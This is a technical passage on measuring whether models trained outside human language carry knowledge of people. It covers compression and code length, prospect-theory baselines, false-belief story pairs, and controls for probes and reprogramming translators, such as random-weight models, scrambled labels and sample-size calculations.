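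The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The author probabilities come from the molecule's structure, and the researchers trained simple probes that recovered individual structural features from those probabilities with a median score of about 0.9. The "author-only" model may therefore have been relying on chemical structure encoded in the probabilities.

Two changes would separate these explanations. Researchers could give the model the real author names instead of probabilities computed from structure, and they could test it on authors who are absent from the training data, as Blevins and Quigley recommend. If a chemistry model does much worse on molecules from unfamiliar laboratories than on equally difficult molecules from familiar ones, it was relying on laboratories' habits. Even then, it might have learned only that a certain type of molecule goes with a certain protein, without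 representing a chemist who has a goal.

### The species that biologists sequence

Protein language models learn from databases of amino acid sequences much as text models learn from sentences, and they assign a probability to any sequence. Researchers often use that probability as a sign of how well a protein works. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found that proteins from some species get systematically higher probabilities regardless of what the protein does, largely because the databases contain more sequences from some species than from others. According to Valence Labs' summary of the work, species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in the models' scores after controlling for the type of protein.

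Human interests shape these databases. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* reports that they overrepresent standard laboratory organisms, pathogens, sequences related to humans, and protein families that are easy to test. This bias seems to affect higher-capacity models more, since *From Likelihood to Fitness* reports that their probabilities reflect uneven sampling more strongly.

A tester can take the same protein from many species and check whether the model's surprisal per amino acid falls as the number of database entries for the species rises. Suppose the average is 1.2 bits for a laboratory bacterium and 1.6 for an obscure one. Over a protein of 300 amino acids, the difference would be 120 bits. Part of it could be natural, because some species have many close relatives, which makes their proteins easier to predict. The tester would therefore train a control model with the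 same design on equal numbers of sequences from each species. Whatever part of the difference disappears in the control came from biologists' choices of what to sequence.

This is the weakest kind of evidence in the section, because a model can show the bias just from training on more data from some species, without learning to predict any choice biologists make.

### A sure sum or a gamble

Some data records human decisions directly as numbers. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. 80% of the participants took the sure 3,000, although someone who maximises expected value (the average payoff over many tries) would take the gamble, which is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200.

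They then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. The expected values, 750 and 800, were in the same proportion as before, but this time 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed to explain such choices, replaces amounts and probabilities with subjective versions. With the typical values they estimated in 1992, the formulas for gains are:

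v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

An 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61, while certainty gets a weight of 1. This makes the gamble worth about 900 and the sure sum about 1,150, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure sum. In the second problem, the weights are 0.26 and 0.29. The 4,000 option is worth about 385 and the 3,000 option about 335, so the theory also predicts the switch to the 4,000 option.

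To score these theories with log loss, a tester has to turn values into probabilities. If the two options are worth U₄ and U₃, a simple rule is

P(4,000 option) = U₄^k / (U₄^k + U₃^k)

where k = 0 gives even odds and a large k makes the better option almost certain.

| Predictor | 4,000 option, first problem | 4,000 option, second problem | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, k = 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.05 bits |
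| Expected value, best possible k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| Prospect theory, k = 5 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.83 bits |
| Share of people who chose it | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.83 bits |

Expected value gives the same forecast for both problems because the ratio is the same. It favors the 4,000 option, which people chose less than half the time overall, so it can do no better than even odds. Prospect theory comes close to the best possible score, but k = 5 was chosen to suit these two problems. A proper test would use many problems and fit k on problems outside the test set.

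The same test works for a tabular model, which predicts a missing column from rows of numbers. Each row would contain two amounts, two probabilities and a person's choice, and all answers to one problem would have to go either in the examples or in the test set. Expected value is the domain baseline. A score near that of prospect theory would mean that the model has captured the main regularities psychologists know about, and a better score would mean that it has found others.

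The tester has to show the model some completed rows to define the task, and the model may learn everything it needs from them. Its score after a handful of rows is therefore better evidence of prior knowledge than its score after thousands. As a control, the tester can have the model learn to predict an artificial chooser that follows an equally complicated but arbitrary rule. If the model needs fewer rows to predict people, it probably already contained information about human choices.

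A tester could also show a model only choices about gains and see whether it predicts choices about losses. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the first problem's amounts into losses, the preference reversed: 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, though the gamble loses more on average. A model could predict this reversal just by flipping its answer whenever the signs flip, so the tester would also need problems where that shortcut fails, such as gambles that mix gains and losses.

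None of this requires the model to represent a mind, because prospect theory is itself a curve fitted to choices. To bring in beliefs, the tester could give each row two columns, one for the true probability and one for the probability the person was told. Someone told that the chance is 80% will choose accordingly even if it is really 50%. But if the example rows include cases where the two differ, the model can learn which column predicts the choice without representing that column as a belief. If the columns agree in every example, the model has no way to infer which one the person saw, much as a theorem prover has no way to infer that a renamed symbol stands for what Sally believes.

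## Compressing human text

Ordinary writing is full of information about human culture and language, the broadest kind of social knowledge, but the data a model normally handles may contain little of it. If a tester can feed a piece of writing into a model, the model's code length for the text (its total surprise) measures how well the model predicts what people write. The code length is nearly the text's size when compressed with the model, so compression researchers have already measured it for many models, though rarely to find out what the models know about people.

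### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) show how this works by encoding the text AIXI with an alphabet of only three letters, A, I and X.

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter, which are 0.45 for A, 0.30 for I and 0.25 for X. The first letter is A, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model's probabilities are 0.2 for another A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The coder divides the remaining interval in those proportions and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow it to the interval from 0.322 to 0.341.

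Each step multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the letter that occurred. The final width, 0.019, is therefore the probability the model gave the whole text, and the surprise of the text is −log₂(0.019), or 5.7 bits.

The coder now must specify a number inside this interval in as few bits as possible. It repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper half, until the remaining piece lies entirely inside the interval. For AIXI this takes seven halvings and gives 0101010, which stands for the piece from 0.328 to 0.336. An ordinary text file would use 32 bits for the same four letters.

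The code is never much longer than the surprise, because a piece at most half as wide as the interval always fits somewhere inside it. The coder therefore needs no more bits than the surprise rounded up, plus one:

code length < −log₂ P(text) + 2

This overhead of less than two bits applies once to the whole text, so it is negligible over a million bytes. A tester can skip producing the compressed file and just add up the model's surprisal over the text.

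To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way, and finds which part contains the number. The file can be so short because the receiver already has the model, without which the file can't be decoded. A predictor that gave A, I and X a probability of one third each at every step would have a total surprise of 6.3 bits for AIXI instead of 5.7. Over a long text, such differences add up, and the total measures how much better one model predicts the text than another.

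### The shortest description

Ideally, a tester would measure how much the model shortens the best possible description of the text:

information about the text = K(text) − K(text | model)

K(text), the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. K(text | model) is the length of the shortest such program that can also use the model. If the model contains nothing relevant, the two lengths are equal. If the model has memorised the text, the second program only has to locate it in the model.

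Nobody can compute either term. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a text, one would have to know what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow. A compressor gives only an upper limit on the shortest program's length, because the compressed file and its decompressor together make one program that prints the text.

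Subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a limit on the difference, and the result can depend mostly on the choice of compressor. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, compressed a gigabyte of Reddit posts in several ways. Their own small transformer, trained on other text, reduced the posts to 217 megabytes. The table shows how much the transformer appears to save against three estimates of the first term.

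| Compressor used for K(text) | Compressed size | Apparent saving from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 394 MB | 177 MB |
| LZMA2, a stronger one | 286 MB | 69 MB |
| Transformer that learns from scratch as it reads | 204 MB | −13 MB |

The 217 megabytes include the model's weights, which the second term should exclude because the receiver already has the model. The weights take up at most 40 megabytes, so removing them would shift every row by the same modest amount and would not reduce the disagreement.

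A tester can avoid an arbitrary choice by using a control model's code length as the first term. The saving is then that length minus the tested model's code length.

Arithmetic coding can overestimate the second term because it uses only the model's predictions of the next symbol, while the ideal program could use anything inside the model. Like AlphaGo Zero, a model may have knowledge that doesn't show up in its predictions, so a long code is weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the text.

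### Getting text into a model that has no words

The easiest case is a model that works on bytes, the 8-bit units in which computers store data. A byte has 256 possible values, and each unaccented English letter takes one byte. A model trained on the bytes of images can therefore accept the bytes of a novel without any change. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) represents high-quality sound in bytes by splitting each measurement of the sound wave into two or three of them. This makes 256 symbols enough at any precision, but the sequences become longer.

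A model with its own alphabet needs a fixed code for converting text into that alphabet. Protein models read 20 letters, one for each amino acid. Two letters make 400 pairs, enough to cover the 256 values of a byte. The tester can number the letters from 0 to 19, divide each byte by 20, and write the quotient and remainder as letters. If the numbering is alphabetical, the letter "t", which is byte 116 or 5 × 20 + 16, becomes GT, and the word "the" becomes GTGFGC.

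Models waste probability on the 144 amino-acid pairs that this code never uses. A model that gives every amino acid a probability of 1/20 has a surprise of 8.64 bits per pair, although each pair encodes only 8 bits. The tester should set the probability of the unused pairs to zero and rescale the rest, which lowers this model's surprise to exactly 8 bits per byte.

The code has no natural connection to proteins, so a frozen protein model can save bits only by picking up patterns as it reads, such as how often GC, the pair for "e", appears, or by accident, if common English letters happen to map to common amino acids. Averaging over several randomly chosen codes reduces the effect of these accidental savings.

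A tester can give English text to a theorem prover that writes proofs symbol by symbol by putting the text in comments, which the proof checker ignores. In Lean, the passage can go after two hyphens, which start a comment. This gives the prover its best chance of using any English it learned from proof libraries. A story is unusual in a Lean comment, so the tester should begin with a page of similar writing and score only what follows it.

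Other models can't be tested this way. A Go program outputs probabilities only for legal moves, so it can't be used to encode ordinary text as a series of moves. The board has 361 points, enough to give each of the 256 byte values its own, but the stone for the first "e" would still be on the board when the second "e" came up. The program gives that illegal move zero probability, so the code length would be infinite. Aurora, the weather model, outputs one forecast instead of a set of probabilities, so it has no code length unless someone adds an assumption about how large its errors are.

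Some protein models are borderline cases because they predict a hidden letter from the letters on both sides, and a receiver who decodes from left to right doesn't have the later letters yet. The tester would have to hide everything after the current position, and such inputs may have been rare in these models' training.

### Text models on images and sound

The best-known experiments do the reverse, using models of text to compress other data. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 and Chinchilla, two families of large language models trained mostly on text, and small transformers that they trained only on Wikipedia. They cut a gigabyte of each kind of data into chunks of 2,048 bytes. To turn images and sound into characters that the language models accept, they halved the value of each byte, mapping 256 values onto 128, and stored the lost bit separately, counting it in the compressed size.

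The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the models' weights. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and sound.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Recorded speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| Wikipedia transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 |
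| Wikipedia transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The largest model compressed photographs and speech better than formats designed for them. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that the training text included encoded images or sound. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the patterns of a sequence as it reads, without any change to its weights. Compression generally improved as the models got further into a chunk, which supports this explanation.

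The small transformers expanded the photographs and recordings to about 1.5 to 2.3 times their original size. A predictor that gave every byte the same probability would have left their size unchanged. The small transformers did worse because they had learned from text that many byte values almost never occur, so they gave very low probabilities to bytes that did occur in these files.

A domain-restricted model could compress text well or badly for reasons unrelated to what it knows about people. A large model may compress English well just because it learns quickly from context. Even gzip, which contains no English and mainly looks for repeated strings, stores Reddit posts in about 3.2 bits per byte. A small model may need far more than 8 bits per byte because its training made it overconfident. The tester can correct for this by flattening the model's probabilities, as with the chess predictors.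 With enough flattening, any model reaches 8 bits per byte, so a result below that reflects some real pattern in its predictions.

The success with sound also depends on the format. Delétang and colleagues reduced each sound measurement in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, to 8 bits, and Llama 2 compressed the recordings better than FLAC. Long and colleagues repeated the method with Llama 2 on higher-quality recordings. At LibriSpeech's original 16 bits, FLAC shrank the recordings by a factor of 1.74 and Llama 2 by 1.64. Llama 2 won only one of twelve comparisons, on 8-bit clips of spoken digits, where FLAC made the files larger than the originals.

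Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues came closest to testing a domain-restricted model on human text. They trained byte-level transformers of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or on mixtures of these. They then froze the weights and used the models to compress a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources outside the training set. The models compressed the kinds of data they had trained on better than general-purpose programs did, but they failed to beat the standard compressors on other kinds.

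Adding images or sound to the training data didn't help with compressing text either. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of pure text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus an equal amount of images or sound.

The sound in this experiment was people talking, but each model read only 4,096 bytes at a time. At 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, that is about an eighth of a second, shorter than most spoken words. The models could therefore learn what voices sound like, but hardly anything about what people say. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of this size, since the much larger language models did transfer to new kinds of data.

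### How compression relates to ability

A shorter code length is interesting only if it corresponds to something a model can do. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits each model needed per character of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using recent text the models were unlikely to have trained on. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.93 between average bits per character and average benchmark score.

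The compressed text has to match the ability being tested. The relation became much weaker when the researchers used compression of general web pages to predict mathematics scores, or compression of code to predict scores for knowledge and common sense. A tester interested in social knowledge should therefore compress writing about people, such as stories, letters or gossip. The study doesn't show whether this would predict performance on theory-of-mind tasks, because none of its 12 benchmarks tested theory of mind and every model had trained on large amounts of human text.

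A few million characters are enough, since the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million, so the test takes little compute. The transformer that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used for text took more than five days to compress a gigabyte, but at that speed it would compress a million bytes in under eight minutes.

The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two models. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and different models divide text differently. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured how many bits 56 open models needed to encode a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer bits per token than Qwen3-8B (2.82 against 2.87), but Qwen needed fewer bits per byte (0.679 against 0.687) because its tokens cover slightly more text. Testers should compare models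 in bits per byte, since the size of a byte doesn't depend on the model.

Yuan and colleagues also found that models get worse at compressing plain text when developers train them further to follow instructions and reason. Huang and colleagues had left out such models for this reason. Many theorem provers are language models trained at length with reinforcement learning on proofs, so a poor result on English might come from that later training instead of a lack of knowledge. If the developers have kept the version from before that training, the tester should score it too.

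Results also depend on the language of the text. On a measure that combines compression with the amount of computation used, Llama-3 ranked third among 11 series of models on English documents and last on Chinese web pages. An English-only test could miss what a model has learned about people from writing in another language.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on sets of weights for particular subjects and attached them to a language model. This made lossless compression about twice as good as with the original model alone. They compressed text written by language models, which may be easier to predict than human writing, so the gain on human stories could differ.

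### Stories about people and descriptions of minerals

When a model compresses a story, most of the reduction in size comes from its knowledge of spelling, grammar and common phrases, which helps just as much with a geology handbook. The tester therefore needs to compare the story with a second text that uses the same language but contains little about people.

In an invented example, a tester gives both a control model and the tested model a million bytes of stories about people and a million bytes of descriptions of minerals.

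| Text | Control model | Tested model | Saving per byte | Saving over a million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about people | 2.50 bits | 2.30 bits | 0.20 bits | 25 kilobytes |
| Descriptions of minerals | 2.60 bits | 2.41 bits | 0.19 bits | 23.75 kilobytes |

The model saves 25 kilobytes on the stories and almost as much on the minerals. Only the difference of 0.01 bits per byte, or 1.25 kilobytes in all, is specific to stories about people, and the rest comes from knowledge of English.

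Even the 1.25 kilobytes may not reflect social knowledge. Stories contain more dialogue, pronouns and past-tense verbs than mineral descriptions do, and a model can learn these patterns without any idea of why characters act as they do. Conversely, if the tested model had read a lot of geology, its saving on the minerals would be unusually large and would hide some of its knowledge of people. Stories about storms or machines, written in the same style, would make a closer comparison than a handbook.

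### Passages that differ in what a character has seen

A tester can remove nearly all the effects of style by changing only what a character knows. For example, one version of a passage could read: "Nora puts a letter in the drawer and goes out. While she is out, Ivo moves it to the chest. Nora comes back for the letter and opens the drawer." If Nora acts on what she has seen, she should open the drawer in this version, and the chest in a second version where she stays in the room and watches Ivo.

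The tester measures the model's surprise at the last word, for both words in both versions, and calculates

belief score = [S(chest) − S(drawer)] when Nora was out + [S(drawer) − S(chest)] when Nora watched

where S is the surprise in bits. The table compares three made-up models.

| Model | Out: drawer | Out: chest | Watched: drawer | Watched: chest | Belief score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows what Nora saw | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 bits |
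| Expects the last place mentioned | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Knows only that "drawer" is the commoner word | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The two models that ignore what Nora saw score zero because their gain in one version equals their loss in the other. The measure also cancels differences in length and frequency between the two words.

A model could still get a high score by linking the word "out" to the first container. In a third version, Nora goes out but watches Ivo through the window, so she should open the chest. The tester also needs many new stories of this kind, since the Sally-Anne story may be in the model's training data.

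The example also shows why total code length is an insensitive measure of belief tracking. The passage is 144 bytes long and takes about 330 bits at 2.3 bits per byte. Tracking what Nora saw changes that total by two or three bits, or less than 1%. Few passages in ordinary stories depend so clearly on what a character has seen, so a model could be good at tracking beliefs and barely reduce its total code length.

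Paired passages work only for a model that can process the language well enough to follow the story. A protein model that processes "Nora" as a string of amino acids would probably score zero, whatever it had learned about agents.

### Frozen weights and weights that change while reading

In most of these experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed during the test, so the code length reflects what the model had learned beforehand, plus whatever it learned from the context. Another kind of compressor keeps training as it compresses the text. It encodes a block, then adjusts its weights to predict that block better before encoding the next. The receiver decodes each block and makes the same adjustments, so its weights match and the sender doesn't have to transmit them.

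This method can compress a gigabyte of text very well even if the model starts with no knowledge, because the model learns as it goes. The transformer that reduced the Reddit posts to 204 megabytes began with random weights and learned only from the posts. It did slightly better than the frozen transformer trained on 165 gigabytes of other text, if the frozen model's weights are included in its compressed size.

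If the tester lets the tested model and a control with random weights both train on the same text as they read it, say a million bytes, the informative part is the beginning.

| Part of the text | Control model | Tested model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 bytes | 6.0 bits per byte | 5.0 bits per byte | 1,250 bytes |
| Next 90,000 bytes | 3.5 bits per byte | 3.2 bits per byte | 3,375 bytes |
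| Last 900,000 bytes | 2.4 bits per byte | 2.4 bits per byte | 0 |

In these invented figures, the tested model is a full bit per byte ahead at first, but its average saving is only 0.037 bits per byte. The early lead could come from knowledge of text or from weights that learn any new kind of data faster. Repeating the test on the mineral descriptions helps to separate the two, since a general advantage in learning should show up there too.

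Testing with frozen weights measures what the model knows now, so it is the right choice for checking whether the developers have kept out knowledge of people. Letting the weights change measures how quickly the model could acquire that knowledge, which bears on Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that a capable system might soon learn about the people around it. It also gives a model that is given text in an unfamiliar code, such as the protein model reading pairs of amino acids, a chance to learn the code before the tester judges what it knows.

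## Whose knowledge a score measures, and how little of it a test can detect

Tests other than compression can also give a score that mixes what a model knew beforehand with what it learned during the test. The knowledge behind a good score can be in three places.

The tester wants to find out whether the knowledge behind a score is in the tested model. It may instead be in the encoding, as when a prover concludes that Sally looks in the basket because someone wrote a rule linking seeing to belief into its assumptions. Or the model may have learned it during the test.

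A tester can check whether the encoding supplies the answers by giving the same items to a program that knows nothing about people, such as an automated reasoner that only applies the rules it receives. If the program does as well as the tested model, the encoding supplied the answers. It is harder to separate what a model already knew from what it learned during the test.

### Frozen tests and trained tests

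In a trained test, unlike a frozen one, the model trains on examples of the task before the tester scores it on new ones. Most of the belief experiments with neural networks were trained tests, including Standoff, whose networks did poorly on belief states missing from their training. Such experiments measure what a network of a certain design can learn from certain examples and reveal little about what any existing model knows.

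A trained test can still measure prior knowledge if the tester counts how many examples the model needs. Suppose the tested model reaches 90% accuracy after 200 examples and a copy with random weights needs 5,000. The tested model's earlier training then saved it 4,800 examples. As with compression, part of that saving may come from a general skill at learning, which a control model trained on unrelated material should share.

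Frozen models still learn from examples in their input, so the tester should use only a few, as with the gambles, and report how many.

The main drawback of frozen tests is that many models can't accept the task as input. A Go program, for example, has no input for Standoff's boxes and treats. A compromise is to freeze the model and train a small network, here called a translator, to convert the task into the model's input format. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) calls this family of methods "reprogramming" and divides it into changing the input and matching the output to the new task.

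### Where translators came from

The method began in security research. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) asked whether an attacker could make someone else's image classifier do a different job without changing its weights. They used six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. To make a network count squares, they put a small picture of squares in the middle of a larger image and trained the surrounding pixels, which were the same for every picture. The network's first ten categories stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

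All six networks counted the squares correctly at least 97.6% of the time. With different surrounding pixels, they recognised handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy. The surrounding pixels were the same for every digit, so the frozen networks must have done the processing that distinguished the digits.

This doesn't mean that the networks already knew about digits. When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that the digits no longer looked like anything in a photograph, accuracy stayed at about 97%. The surrounding pixels seem to have redirected the networks' general processing to a new task. If the same happened with a belief task, a good score would not show that the model knew anything about beliefs.

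Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, did something similar with GPT-2, a language model. They froze its main layers and trained only the input and output layers and some small adjustments inside the network, about 0.086% of the parameters. They compared GPT-2 with two versions whose frozen weights were random. One used the standard random settings, and the other gave each layer's random weights the same average and spread as GPT-2's trained ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

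| Task | GPT-2's trained weights | Random weights, standard settings | Random weights, matched to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a string of bits | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Compare two strings of bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Work out nested list operations | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 |
| Sort photographs into ten classes | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| Predict a protein's fold | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |

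GPT-2 read digits with 98% accuracy, but little of that score came from its knowledge of language. The standard random version of the model reached 91.7%, and a matched random version came within a point of GPT-2. A network trained only to recall bits, which had never seen text, reached 97.8%.

### How a translator can solve the task itself

A translator can be a tiny fraction of the whole system and still be capable. The one in *Time-LLM* (2023), which converts number series into input for a language model, has up to 6.6 million trained parameters, well under 1% of the size of Llama-7B. The smallest version of Maia-3 predicts human chess moves with 5 million parameters, so a translator as large as Time-LLM's might learn to do the same from enough human games, whatever model it was attached to.

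Even a translator that only converts symbols can get correct answers from a network that has learned nothing. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the inner layers of a transformer at their random weights and trained only the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back. These networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and finding the value that follows a given marker in a long list.

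The marker task resembles the first-order questions in Wang and Wang's Sally-Anne stories, which a network can answer by finding the sentence that contains the person's name. A random network with a trained translator might therefore pass a simple false-belief test.

A working translator is not enough to show that the model behind it has relevant knowledge. The evidence comes from model stitching, a related method that trains a layer to connect part of one network to part of another. Researchers have taken a successful connection as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports successful connections between models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and between clustered random noise and image classifiers.

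### Running the translator on a model with random weights

The most important check is to train the same translator on a control model with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this control for measuring unwanted learning by a connecting layer. Random guessing would be too weak a baseline here, as it was for Karvonen's chess probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns against it for the same reason.

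Untrained networks are a fair control only if they are properly scaled. Elsayed and colleagues ran their method on six untrained networks, and five of them recognised only 10% to 45% of digits. They suspected that the random weights might be badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) confirmed that scaling matters. The networks contain layers that rescale internal signals using averages recorded earlier, and an untrained network has recorded none. Englert and Lazić set these averages by passing 50 random images through each network, without changing any weights. With a suitable way of blending the digit into the trained pixels, the six networks then recognised between 72% and 92% of digits. A tester who used the badly scaled control would have attributed far too much of the trained networks' performance to their knowledge.

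The tester should also try the translator with no model behind it. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasting systems built around a trained language model, the same model with random weights, and no language model. In one design, the trained model beat the random one on all 17 datasets but had the lowest error of the three on only 12. On the other five, the system did at least as well without a language model. The random model did worse than no model on all 17, presumably because it garbled the input, so beating it is weak evidence that language training helps. In another design, random weights usually beat having no model. Because either control can be the stronger one, the tester should run both and subtract the better score.

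### Scrambled labels

Another check is to keep the inputs and replace the right answers with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can learn it only by memorising each word's label.

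| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the largest could have learned almost any labelling, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. A tester could run the same check on a translator for Standoff by assigning a random "right" box to each sequence of events and keeping that box whenever the sequence recurs. If the translator also does well on these random answers, it could have memorised the real ones.

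*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random-label check because the best model for random labels only memorises them, which may be a much simpler task than the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe. A tester therefore needs the random-weight control too.

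Labels can also be shuffled within groups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), some positions had higher success rates than others, so probes could have predicted success from an internal state's position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. A tester using belief stories could shuffle answers only among stories with the same number of moves and the same final container. A translator that relies only on those two features will do as well on the shuffled answers as on the real ones.

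### Limiting the translator's size

A translator with very little freedom can't learn the task alone. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) froze two networks that recognise upright handwritten digits and set a new task, deciding whether a digit turned on its side was odd or even. The translator could choose one of four rotations for the image and label each of the network's ten possible answers "odd" or "even". That gives 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible translators, so choosing one takes only 12 bits of information, far too little to learn what digits look like.

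With 50 examples, the error fell below 1% for both networks. On untrained networks, the same translators were wrong 44% and 51% of the time, so the knowledge of digits came from the trained networks.

The experiment also shows that a translator can be too restricted to use what a network has learned. When Ye and colleagues removed the choice of rotation, or allowed only labellings that split the digits at a single point, the error stayed between 34% and 44% even with 3,200 examples, although the network still recognised digits as well as before.

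Zhong and Andreas give a rough guide to how much a larger translator can memorise. Their partly random transformers stored about 0.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, Lu and colleagues' 106,000 trained parameters could hold about 43,000 bits, enough to give the correct box in roughly 18,700 Standoff trials if the test repeats training trials.

No practical limit on the translator's size will stop it from learning a simple rule such as "take the small treat if an opponent is present". The tester should therefore try several sizes and report the margin over the controls at each. A margin that appears with a tiny translator probably comes from the model's knowledge, but if it appears only with a large one, the translator may have learned most of the task.

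### Giving copies of the model known amounts of human data

All these checks guard against crediting a model with knowledge it lacks, but a test can also miss knowledge a model has. The hand-written system that solved every Standoff trial was a positive control, but it had complete knowledge of the task, so its success does not show that the test can detect partial knowledge.

To find out how little human knowledge the test can detect, the tester can train copies of the model on known amounts of human data and run the test on each copy. Suppose the model is a self-play chess program, and the score is its gain over the domain baseline in predicting human moves. The table gives invented results for 20 copies trained on each amount of data, with each copy tested on a fresh sample of positions.

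| Human games added to training | True gain per move | Copies in which the test found a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 2 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 bits | 16 of 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 bits | 20 of 20 |

The smallest amount this test reliably detects is 10,000 games, and the tester should report that number next to the model's own score. The single detection at zero games is a false alarm.

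The copies should get the human data the way the tester suspects the model did. If human games might have slipped into the model's original training, the tester should mix them into the copies' original training too, because knowledge from a final round of training may be easier to detect than knowledge from an early one. Other copies should get the same number of extra games between programs, to check that the gain doesn't come just from more chess. Training many copies of a large model is expensive, so a tester may have to use smaller models and assume that the results carry over.

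### How many items a test needs

The test in the table finds a gain of 0.05 bits in 16 of 20 copies because of the number of positions it uses. For each position, the tester subtracts the tested model's surprise from the baseline's, and the average of these differences is the estimated gain. In the three-predictor chess example, the flattened baseline's surprise minus that of the predictor that knows people is 0 bits when the person plays A, 0.68 bits when they play B, and −1.32 bits when they play C. The average is 0.14 bits, but the difference varies much more than that from position to position.

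The number of independent items needed is

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)²

The factor of 2.8 combines two choices. If there is no real gain, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time, so the average has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n.) If there is a real gain, the test should find it 80% of the time, which adds another 0.84 standard errors. To detect a gain of 0.05 bits when the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the tester needs

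(2.8 × 1.5 / 0.05)² = 84² = 7,056 items

Halving the gain quadruples the number of items needed, to 28,224. Detecting a gain of 0.01 bits, as in the example of stories and minerals, takes 176,400 items with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation differs between models and tasks, so it has to come from a small trial run.

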